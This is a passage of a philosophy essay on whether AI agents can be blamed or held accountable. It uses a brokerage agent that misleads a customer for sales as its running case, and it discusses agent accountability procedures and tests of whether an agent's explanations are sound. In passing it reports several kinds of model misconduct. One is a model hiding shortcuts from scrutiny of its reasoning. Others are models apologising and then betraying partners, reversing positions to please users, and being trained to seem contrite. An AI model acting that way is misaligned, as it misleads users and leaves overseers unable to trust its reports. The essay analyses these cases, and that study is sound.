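Vargas, McGeer and Jefferson defend a more ambitious view of what blame does. Like Schlick and Smart, they justify blame partly by its effects, but Vargas and McGeer stress that it makes people more sensitive to moral reasons. In *Scaffolding agency*, McGeer argues that the reactive attitudes develop, support and maintain the abilities that make someone a responsible agent. She calls her account "proleptic", meaning roughly that treating someone as already having an ability helps them develop it. When Joan reproaches Karim, for example, she treats him as someone who can see why promises matter, which helps him develop that ability.

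McGeer also thinks people use these exchanges to work out what the norms are. As circumstances change, two people may discover through a quarrel that they disagree about what they owe each other. For example, a complaint like Ruth's may be needed to settle whether a broker should mention a lock-in to customers who don't ask. A robot that only followed the norms its designers gave it would take no part in settling new ones.

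Gogoshin (2023), in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, objects that McGeer redefines sensitivity to moral reasons to fit what blame can achieve. McGeer requires only that people respond to the reactive attitudes as a form of moral address. Gogoshin thinks someone could do this and still do the right thing for the wrong reason, like a driver who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a fine rather than to protect pedestrians. Genuine sensitivity to moral reasons doesn't depend on an audience. In her dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, she points out that people sometimes have to do the right thing even though others will blame them for it, as an honest broker would on a sales floor where everyone admired a quick sale.

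Gogoshin adds that McGeer's and Vargas's view works only for an idealised kind of blame. The critic must have sound moral views and the standing to criticise, the criticism must be proportionate, and the person criticised must be disposed to take it well. Most quarrels do not meet these conditions. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025) examines two cases, street gangs and online incel communities, in which a person's social surroundings undermine their moral agency. These cases support McGeer's claim that other people affect which moral reasons someone notices, but also show that this influence can be harmful.

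Gogoshin also uses an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. By his account, Toyota used to blame and fire assembly-line workers for mistakes, so they hid mistakes or blamed one another, and the cars had many defects. The company later started treating mistakes as faults in the system and valuing workers who reported them, and its cars became known for quality. Waller rejects moral responsibility altogether, and many things affect the quality of cars, so the story doesn't prove much. But it resembles the small training run in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which a model whose written reasoning came under pressure left more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

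The Toyota story also raises a problem for Gogoshin's argument about robots. If blame made Toyota's workers worse at following the rules, it doesn't reliably produce conformity. Blame sometimes produces conformity or sensitivity to moral reasons, and sometimes produces neither. It is then unclear why conformity, rather than sensitivity to moral reasons, should define a responsible agent.

Machines would face a harder test on McGeer's view than on Gogoshin's, because they would have to learn from criticism why an act was wrong. Cogley's proposal for machine guilt aims at something like this. Gogoshin agrees that a robot that responded adequately to blame could count as fully responsible on such a view, but philosophers haven't settled what an adequate response would be.

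### Conformity by design

People follow norms partly because disapproval hurts. Gogoshin says that a robot wouldn't have to mind disapproval, because its designers could build in conformity, and that its responsiveness to its programming needn't resemble human sensitivity.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that this origin is the problem. On the theory they use, people's responsibility depends partly on how they came to be as they are, not just on what they can do now. Even if a robot had all the abilities that moral agency usually requires, its history as an engineered product would undermine its autonomy and therefore its responsibility.

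Gogoshin replies that people are products of conditioning too, and that both they and a sufficiently complex robot may still be able to change course. She also cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argued that someone incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting well. This is a fair answer to the claim that programming rules out responsibility altogether, but it doesn't show that outward conformity is enough. A person incapable of cruelty presumably recoils from what it does to the victim, while a robot might avoid the same acts only because a filter blocks them.

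Gogoshin also leaves out sensitivity to approval and disapproval when she moves from people to robots. She says praise and blame require this sensitivity in people, and her dissertation treats it as what makes someone a responsible agent. A robot that conforms by design may not have it. Such a robot would make blame unnecessary in its own work as long as it followed the rules, but it would contain no substitute for shame, and blame wouldn't change it if it broke a rule. Gogoshin suggests that engineers could also let robots learn from people's negative reactions. That would restore the sensitivity, but the robots might then learn to avoid complaints rather than wrongdoing.

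She accepts that it might never be appropriate to blame a responsible robot, relying on Smith's distinction between being culpable and being someone whom others should actively blame. For example, a stranger who overhears Karim's story on the bus may think he is culpable but have no business telling him off, though Joan still can. It is much odder to call an agent responsible if nobody could ever appropriately blame it, especially on a theory that uses praise and blame to identify responsible agents.

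In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue that nothing should have freedom of action unless it can recognise the same right in others and face blame or punishment for undermining their rights. They argue that autonomous machines don't meet this condition.

### Is it enough to look responsible?

Danaher, who described the retribution gap, has also defended ethical behaviourism, which Gogoshin summarises as the view that people should give a robot the same moral status as others who behave the same way. If the capacity to suffer gives a being moral status, people should treat a robot that appears to suffer as having that status, because behaviour is also their only evidence of one another's suffering. This view concerns what people owe to robots, whereas Gogoshin is asking whether robots can be responsible for what they do. The answers can differ, since people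 owe a baby a great deal but don't hold it responsible for anything.

Gogoshin agrees that people have to judge others by their behaviour, but she rejects Danaher's recommendation. If people followed it, they might care for robots that can't care for them in return, or a machine might imitate pain to lure a kind passer-by into danger.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, applies a similar idea to responsibility. He argues that people never have access to one another's minds, and that even courts judge defendants by how they appear. He concludes that people should ascribe "virtual" responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to be a moral agent. He compares this to the theatre, where we judge an actor by whether he seems to have his character's feelings, without asking if they are real. Virtual responsibility would call only for virtual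 blame, so it would be enough for the robot to look unhappy when somebody scolded it. But he doubts that such punishment would do much good and thinks it might make society less humane.

Coeckelbergh and Gogoshin would classify some machines differently. A charming chatbot that often lied might appear to be a moral agent, but it would fail Gogoshin's test. A driverless train that had never broken a rule might come closer to passing her test, though it would not appear to be a moral agent.

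In 2009, Coeckelbergh thought that robots did not yet appear to be moral agents, so people should blame their users and designers. Current language models can explain themselves, apologise and promise to do better, so they are much more likely to pass his test of appearing to be moral agents. This makes the test risky, because a company could train its agent to seem contrite so that people blame the company less.

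Coeckelbergh allows that some perceptions are more adequate than others. But appearances matter to people partly as evidence of something else. Suppose Karim sends Joan a moving letter of apology and she forgives him, but then she learns that his flatmate wrote it. The words of the letter are the same, but she will probably feel cheated, because she thought they showed how Karim felt.

### Responsible in one sense but not in another

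In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) uses Shoemaker's distinction to assess three kinds of responsibility separately. Attributability depends on an agent's character, answerability on its judgement, and accountability on its regard for others. According to Gogoshin, Tigard thinks a machine with one of these features can be responsible in the corresponding sense even if it lacks the others.

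Ruth's agent, for example, may tend to give answers that lead to sales so consistently that the tendency resembles a character trait, and customers can sensibly call it pushy and stop trusting it. If it can give the reasons that actually led to its answer, and change the answer when somebody shows that those reasons were bad, it is answerable to some extent. If it has no regard for Ruth, it isn't accountable, and there is no point in her resenting it.

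Tigard says his account relies less than Coeckelbergh's on how machines appear, and more on people's attitudes and interactions within the moral community. He admits that it departs from the robust kind of responsibility that people ascribe to one another. He also thinks sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that surpasses people in general intelligence.

Gogoshin objects that actual praise and blame don't distinguish so finely between agents' inner qualities. She also points out that agents who lacked some of these qualities would have only a restricted place in the moral community. For a machine, this restriction seems sensible, because customers can then distrust and question the agent without having to resent it. But Smith would deny that attributability alone is a kind of responsibility, and calling it "responsibility" could mislead people. If the brokerage told Ruth that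 its agent was "responsible", she might reasonably expect more than an admission that it was pushy.

### Institutions that answer for those who cannot

Gogoshin concedes that even a responsible robot couldn't give people everything they want from a wrongdoer. It could apologise, compensate the victim and promise to reform, but it couldn't feel guilty, and nobody could forgive it. She accepts that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum" and could lead to scapegoating. In *Robots to Blame*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina argues that blaming robots isn't rationally justifiable.

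Gogoshin replies that many human wrongdoers can't satisfy their victims either, for example because of addiction, mental disorder, poverty or social isolation. For such cases she proposes "alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that take responsibility for those who can't. The institutions would help wrongdoers make amends, or make amends for them, and give them resources to develop moral competence. Victims could turn to the same institutions for what they couldn't get from the wrongdoer. She suggests using these institutions for harm done by robots too.

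In Ruth's case, such an institution might find out why the agent gave her a false answer, explain this to her, get her money back in time for the roof and have the agent retrained. It might also look for other customers who received the same answer. This would help her more than an apology from the agent.

Gogoshin doesn't work out who would pay. Society can reasonably share the burden when people do wrong partly because of misfortunes they didn't choose, but the brokerage chose to use its agent and profited from the sales, so it should bear the cost. The comparison is also weaker because a person recovering from an addiction may badly want to make amends and win back old friends, whereas a machine may have no such interest. In that case, the institution could do little for it beyond retraining.

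In her 2024 paper, Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't be morally responsible, and discusses how people could take responsibility for the harm these systems do. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, for instance, proposes that people involved in developing or using a system could make themselves answerable for it. They would have to explain what happened, apologise, check on the victims and take precautions to prevent it from happening again. Gogoshin warns that taking responsibility for something doesn't give a person control over it.

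She would therefore want everyone with a legitimate stake, or someone representing them, to know what the system does and how often it fails, and to agree to its use, before anyone deploys it. They would then share responsibility for dealing with its mistakes. But Ruth can't inspect the software of every firm she deals with, so she would depend on a representative she might never have met. Even if she had agreed that one answer in a thousand could be wrong, her roof would still leak, and she would still want to know why hers was wrong.

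## What would still be missing from moral accountability?

Suppose the brokerage repays Ruth and retrains its agent, which from then on tells every customer about the lock-in. That fixes the agent's conduct, but many philosophers would still say that nobody has held it morally accountable. They think it lacks something that makes a person a proper target of blame, though they disagree about what that is.

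### The argument from outward form

Their objections have a common structure:

1. An agent is morally accountable only if it has a certain capacity, such as the capacity to feel guilt.
2. Learning signals, guilt scores, fines and filters can make an agent behave as an accountable person would without giving it that capacity.
3. An agent that behaves well because of them may therefore have only the outward form of moral accountability.

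The second premise is hard to deny, at least for filters, so most of the dispute is about the first. Gogoshin in effect rejects the first premise when she claims that praise and blame affect only behaviour. Those who accept it have to name the capacity, and if they require too much, they will exclude people and organisations that nearly everybody holds accountable. The conclusion is only that good behaviour wouldn't prove a machine has the capacity, so some machine could still have it.

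Three cases help to test the candidates. The first is Victor, a human broker and a psychopath. He feels no guilt or sympathy, but he tells every customer about lock-ins because he would otherwise lose his licence. In the second, the brokerage apologises to Ruth, repays her and stops rewarding its agent for sales. In the third, the agent apologises to Ruth at length and then tells the next customer that she can withdraw whenever she likes.

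Language models sometimes behave like the agent in the third case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 apologised after being told that its partner had exploited it, and then betrayed the partner even when the partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. However, no model had actually done what it was apologising for, and the researchers don't claim to measure sincerity.

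### Does blame need someone who can feel?

Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against harming people without good cause, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. For example, the agent has to see that firing a loaded gun at somebody's head falls under the rule against killing. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all of this requires consciousness.

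Judging by its answers, a current language model can do most of the things on this list, so the list alone gives us little reason to require consciousness. Himma has a stronger argument, that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational only towards beings that can experience states like pride and shame. This fits Joan's reproach, which would be odd if Karim couldn't feel anything about it. But people also censure others to protest or to show bystanders what the rules are, and as Altehenger and Menges pointed out, neither purpose depends on what the target feels.

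Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, tries to explain why feeling matters. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without conscious experience. Véliz imagines moral zombies, who give to charity, insult people and betray their friends just as we do, but never feel pain, empathy or remorse. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some ways, because algorithms help decide who gets a job or goes to jail without feeling anything. If moral zombies couldn't be moral agents, algorithms can't be either.

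Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. A robot that offers to carry somebody's shopping is following an instruction, and has no idea what aching arms are like. Véliz argues that acting for a moral reason requires caring about it, and that a being without feelings can't care about anything. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. The guilt score in Arkin's armed robot fits this description.

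Véliz doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. This leaves it unclear how much experience is enough. An agent doesn't need to know what a toothache is like to see that Ruth was misled about her savings. But if nothing had ever mattered to it, it might have only a second-hand idea of how bad it was for her to find out when water was coming through the ceiling.

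A functionalist would object that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz gives two replies. One is that programmers can only give a machine proxies for morality, which will fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, a robot that must never make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This example is dated, because a current language model can account for the fact that a crying child may need the vaccine. Learning signals that track complaints show that the general worry is still sound. But bad incentives can corrupt beings with feelings too, so the problem of proxies doesn't show that moral agency requires feeling.

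Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, they will excuse the designers and managers. "Punishing robots would be mere staging", she writes, because locking up a robot is a punishment only if the robot values its freedom. The risk of excusing the people responsible is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it can't show that algorithms aren't moral agents.

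Victor can feel pain and fear but has no moral convictions, which is a problem for the view that feeling is enough for moral agency. Véliz answers that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that moral emotions such as guilt may also be necessary. She doesn't count psychopaths as full moral agents. She adds that psychopaths who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, so a lack of feeling may partly explain their indifference to other people's suffering. This evidence is only a correlation, and several philosophers, including Scanlon and Smith, think psychopaths are morally responsible.

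The brokerage is a bigger difficulty, because it feels nothing. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, points out that people boycott a company that dumps sewage in a river, although they know the company isn't conscious. He adds that small children and people with dementia are conscious, but we don't usually hold them responsible. Consciousness would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several other philosophers who have separated moral standing or agency from consciousness, including Semler (2024), who argued that the core capacities for moral agency don't require it.

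But a company has people in it. The philosopher Stephanie Collins accepts that companies can be responsible, provided they have human members who can be aware that the company will do wrong. On her view, the brokerage qualifies because somebody there can feel bad about Ruth, while the agent alone doesn't qualify. This seems the best version of the requirement, and it fits how people talk to companies, since a customer who demands an apology usually hopes a person will read the letter.

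For Leibo and colleagues, an AI system's accountability doesn't depend on whether it can intend or suffer. They imagine a system that carries out a dead person's will, dividing an estate among relatives and running a charitable foundation, and they think what matters is whether it is a good executor. This is convincing if the heirs want only their money and an accurate record, but less so if the executor has cheated them and they want it to understand what it did.

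### Acting for the right reasons

According to the summary in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even if autonomous weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, deploying them would be wrong because they couldn't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who may obey the rules of war but doesn't see the harm a shot would do as a reason to hold his fire. Many people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war, even if they shot only legitimate targets. The philosophers accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people.

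Victor is like this soldier. He tells Ruth the truth, but not for her sake. This matters in practice too. If the regulator announced that it would check no sales in August, Victor would have no reason to mention lock-ins until September, whereas an honest broker would still mention them. Likewise, if the brokerage has reformed only because it fears a lawsuit, its customers should worry about what it will do once it no longer fears one.

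*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers often fall short too. A weapon that can't act for a wrong reason may be morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Applied to brokers, this is a good argument for filters, because a filter never lies to earn a commission. It is a weaker argument for agents that learn, such as Ruth's, which did something very like putting a commission before a customer. If her agent had no reasons at all, then the bad reason belongs to the people who rewarded it for sales, and the customer is no better off.

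Cogley argues in The Gradient that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from noncombatants, which means making the same distinctions that human soldiers make. Such a machine would indeed have to detect many of the facts that count as moral reasons. But an agent can detect those facts without caring about the people affected. Victor knows exactly which customers the lock-in would hurt and has no concern for them.

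Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, because people can only program it one way or another. That is no longer true of language models, at least on the surface. If a customer points out that the agent has overlooked a clause, it will often change its answer. But it may also change its answer when the customer is wrong. Ufeoshi and colleagues mention earlier research in which language models apologised or reversed their stated positions simply to satisfy a user. An agent that responds to reasons should change its answer in response to good arguments much more often than bad ones, and its developers can measure this without first deciding whether it is conscious.

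### Is anyone there to receive the blame?

Macnamara argues in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* that blame is addressed to the wrongdoer and calls for a particular response, which philosophers call uptake. She compares it to telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother does it instead, the rooms are clean but the demand has failed, because it was addressed to the children. Blame likewise requires the wrongdoer to feel guilty and express the guilt by apologising and making amends. Only a being capable of uptake can fill the role of the person blamed, so she concludes that only such a being is a morally responsible agent. Blaming anyone else is like promising a carrot to a donkey, which can't be a party to a promise even if the speaker says all the right words.

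One objection is that people often resent others without telling them, and unspoken resentment doesn't look like communication. Macnamara compares it to a "No Trespassing" sign that is still in the garage, which is already a message though nobody has put it up. She thinks resentment is a message because of its function, in the same sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. In the past, resentment often made wrongdoers feel guilty and repair the damage. This helped hold communities together, and people who grow up in such communities learn to care about moral values and so to feel resentment themselves.

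The philosopher Matthew Talbert raises a harder objection. Prisoners in Nazi concentration camps surely blamed their guards, and it would be strange to say that this made sense only because a guard might have repented at the last moment. If blame can be appropriate when it gets no response, Talbert asks, why can't it be appropriate when the target is incapable of responding? Macnamara replies, building on the philosopher Gary Watson's work, that people who won't respond differ from people who can't. Mafiosi and white supremacists do occasionally return to a moral outlook they had suppressed, but a psychopath never had one to return to. Blaming a psychopath therefore mistakes him for someone who can respond, whatever results the blame has.

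Smith, who regards blame as a form of protest, thinks it is sometimes addressed only to the community, as when people blame long-dead slaveholders. Macnamara instead compares blame to an open letter, which is addressed to one person but meant for others to read as well. Suppose Ruth writes an angry review addressed to the agent. The regulator and other customers can still respond to it, but on Macnamara's view she has addressed it to something that can't be held responsible.

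Victor can't take up blame either, although a fine would work very well on him. The brokerage can do better, since somebody there will open Ruth's letter, feel ashamed and send her a cheque. The agent that apologises and repeats the act is the most misleading of the three, because it says what people usually say when they take up blame. But it makes no amends and doesn't change, so it would fail to take up blame even if guilt didn't have to be felt.

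An agent that did make amends and change would be a much better test of the argument. Macnamara mentions in a note that someone might claim that blame seeks a kind of uptake that doesn't require moral competence, but she doesn't discuss this because nobody had yet argued for it in print. Machine guilt, with a duty to tell the victim and put things right, would be a candidate for this kind of uptake. Her account of function gives it some support. If resentment persisted because it led people to repair relationships, a machine that acknowledged its wrongs and repaired them without feeling anything would provide much of the same benefit. Macnamara could reply that guilt leads people to make repairs, and that repairs without guilt would stop as soon as they became burdensome. That may well be true of Victor, but whether it is true of a machine depends on how people build it.

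Babushkina, in *Robots to Blame*, argues that blame, resentment, forgiveness and punishment have rational conditions that robots don't meet. She also thinks blaming robots is morally wrong in itself. If the agent had no attitude towards Ruth, it has none to renounce, so she can stop being angry with it but can't forgive it in Strawson's sense.

People still blame machines. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, had 347 participants judge an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new kind of fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more blame participants shifted to it from its human user. This is a reason to fear scapegoating, since developers advertise how sophisticated their systems are. But blaming the user less may be partly reasonable if the system was better placed to detect the danger, so the shift alone doesn't prove that anyone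 escaped blame they deserved.

### Can a designed agent be responsible?

Courtenage's objection to machines concerns where their goals come from. He doesn't think a lack of consciousness disqualifies them. Suppose one man secretly limits another's options so that the second man has to either steal from a woman or spread lies about her. The second man may still be responsible for hurting her, because he may be doing just what he wants. But if the first man secretly plants the desire to hurt her in the second man's mind, the second man isn't responsible, even though he acts on his own desires and nobody forces him.

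Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine. Its designers decide what it will pursue and how it will choose, and if they didn't, they couldn't be sure it would serve their purpose. Making some of its choices random doesn't free it, because the designers also decided that it should follow the random result. Letting it rewrite its own code doesn't help either, since it would judge every change by standards that came from its designers.

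Companies are designed too, so by this argument the brokerage might not be responsible either. Courtenage replies that a company's will includes the wills of its members, whom its founders didn't design. The directors can decide that honesty matters more than sales and rewrite the firm's policies. Developers can rewrite a machine too, but they aren't part of it. An A-corp that left every decision to software would therefore be no more responsible than the agent that ran it.

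Unlike Macnamara's argument, this one gives no reason to excuse Victor, because nobody planted his indifference in him. But he didn't choose to be indifferent any more than the agent chose to favour sales. If a surgeon had secretly made him that way, he would think and act exactly as he does now. It isn't obvious why having a designer should excuse an agent when having an unlucky brain doesn't excuse Victor. Hakli and Mäkelä also think that an engineered history undermines responsibility, so they face the same question.

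Courtenage concedes at the end that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its design were weak enough. After all, the influence of parents and teachers doesn't excuse people from everything they later do. He imagines a robot whose most specific goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn for itself how to do that. He doesn't say how weak the design would have to be.

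Language models seem closer to that threshold than the facial recognition systems he discusses, because their developers don't write out their goals one by one and training often produces behaviour that nobody wanted. Manipulators usually get what they want, so it is odd to call a model its developers' puppet when it acts against their wishes. But a model's behaviour can surprise its designers without being free, as Courtenage's point about randomness shows. Ruth's agent is a particularly bad candidate for responsibility, since it misled her in pursuit of exactly what the brokerage had rewarded.

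### Which objections matter for controlling conduct?

None of these arguments shows that fines, filters or retraining can't work. People restrain a man under someone else's control, and they train dogs without assuming that dogs understand morality. If every customer hears about the lock-in, it makes no difference to their savings whether the agent feels anything or who gave it its goals. The objections from feeling and from origin are therefore mainly reasons not to call the result moral accountability. The objection from origin also helps with control, because it draws attention to the designers, who can change the agent.

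Unlike the other objections, those about reasons and uptake each contain a prediction about how the agent will behave. One is that an agent that is honest only because it benefits from honesty will stop being honest when the benefit ends. The other is that an agent that can't recognise a wrong as a wrong won't look for other customers it has misled. Engineers who care only about conduct should take these predictions seriously, even if they don't accept the philosophical conclusions. They may find other ways to get the same results, such as checks that never stop.

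An agent can also be controlled without being accountable. Victor is a better choice of broker than the agent that apologises and repeats the act, at least while the regulator is watching, because Victor's customers keep their money. But if Ruth wants somebody to recognise what happened to her, neither of them can help, and she would do better to write to the brokerage.

### Agents that ask one another for explanations

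A machine may be able to meet the demand for reasons even if it can't feel guilt. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose building agents that can account for their actions and demand that others do the same. These agents would take part in the accountability process alongside people, whereas most earlier work treated AI systems as things for people to hold to account.

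Accountability is hard to define. A review of 217 articles about the accountability of charities and similar organisations found 113 different conceptions of it. One account draws on several fields to describe a process with three phases. The agent first reports what it did. The other party then questions it, and the agent can explain or defend itself. Finally, the other party reaches a judgement and chooses a remedy. The remedy may be a sanction, but it may also be compensation, a correction of the error, or a change that prevents the same thing from happening again.

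The paper's main example is set after an invented earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes a longer route, meets an obstacle that wasn't on its map and arrives hours late, by which time the wounded are in much worse condition. The human operator asks why it didn't request a special mapping flight. It replies that its rules allow this only for high-priority missions when the map is at least a day old. Its mission had high enough priority, but its map was only two hours old. The operator accepts the explanation, lowers the minimum map age to one hour and sends a large drone with the supplies. The operator also tells the mapping drones to fly more often and put off their maintenance.

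That last order turns out to be a mistake when several drones break down a few days later. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a technician about the likely effects. From then on, operators have to consult a technician before they reduce maintenance.

Nobody punishes the supply robot, because it followed its rules and the rules were at fault. A fine or a low reward would not have revealed this, and neither would Ye and Steinhardt's platform, where the accused never got a hearing. In the example, people and machines also answer for their decisions in the same process, which makes it harder to blame everything on the machine.

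This is still hypothetical, and Cranefield and Oren present their proposal as a research agenda. An agent would have to decide what to record before it knew what anyone would ask, then shorten that record into something a person could follow. Somebody would also have to decide when an inquiry was worth the trouble. If a taxi driver promises to reach the airport in 20 to 30 minutes and takes 31, most passengers would let it go unless they had missed an expensive flight. Each inquiry may also add another rule, until agents spend much of their time on paperwork. Cranefield and Oren suggest that this is already a common complaint among university staff.

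*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. When people give each other reasons, they keep track of what everyone has committed to and hold one another to it. The paper calls this scorekeeping, and argues that language models produce statements for people to assess but don't keep score themselves. If so, people could evaluate an agent's account, but the agent wouldn't be bound by it as Karim is bound by what he tells Joan.

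### When is an account more than a performance?

The word "account" has long meant both a record to be checked and a justification meant to persuade. The steward of an estate kept books, which an auditor could check against clear standards. Elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year, and those who failed to persuade it could face trial, exile or even death. Language models are very good at giving persuasive accounts, but for an agent's account to be worth anything, it has to be more like the steward's books, which someone else could verify.

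Cranefield and Oren suggest building a simulated environment where researchers could test, among other things, whether an account is a sound explanation of what an agent did. They don't say how to score an account's soundness, but some checks are fairly obvious.

The simplest way to check an agent's account is to compare it with records that the agent can't alter. The supply robot reported that its map was two hours old, and the operator could look that up. Records are less useful for checking why an agent acted, because an agent can cite a true fact that didn't influence its action.

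One can test whether a fact influenced an agent's decision by changing the fact and running the case again. For example, if the robot's case is rerun with a map that is 25 hours old, the robot should ask for a mapping flight. Suppose Ruth's agent explains that it missed the lock-in because the clause was on page 40. The brokerage can move the clause to page 1 and ask the same question. If the agent still says that Ruth can withdraw at any time, its explanation was wrong.

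An agent should also be able to reject a false accusation. Claude apologised even after mutual cooperation, and if an agent apologises when it has done nothing wrong, its apologies don't show whether it did anything wrong. The brokerage could test its agent by accusing it of misleading a customer about the lock-in when the agent had in fact told the customer about it, then checking whether the agent corrected the record.

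Then one has to watch what the agent does. Ufeoshi and colleagues asked each model to choose a reason for its decision about apologising, such as remorse, politeness or repairing trust, before it made its next move. If a model says it wants to repair trust and then betrays its partner, they call this a mismatch between language and behaviour and don't infer that it was lying. That caution is sensible, but the partner loses out either way. The scenarios ended after one further move, so the study can't show whether a change would have lasted. A better test would follow the agent through many conversations, including some in which honesty would lose a sale.

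To address the doubt about scorekeeping, the brokerage could also show its agent a record of another agent that had misled a customer in the same way, and ask for a judgement. If the agent condemned in others what it excused in itself, or remembered everyone's promises except its own, it wouldn't be keeping score in any useful sense. *Asymmetric Communication* might imply that even consistent judgements would be only further statements for people to assess. But it is hard to see what difference the doubt would then make to anyone who had to work with the agent.

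An agent that passed all these checks would be answerable to a considerable extent, but it might still be incapable of guilt. Victor could pass them too. If Ruth asked him why he had warned her about the lock-in, he could truthfully say that he wanted to keep his licence, and she would know how far to trust him.
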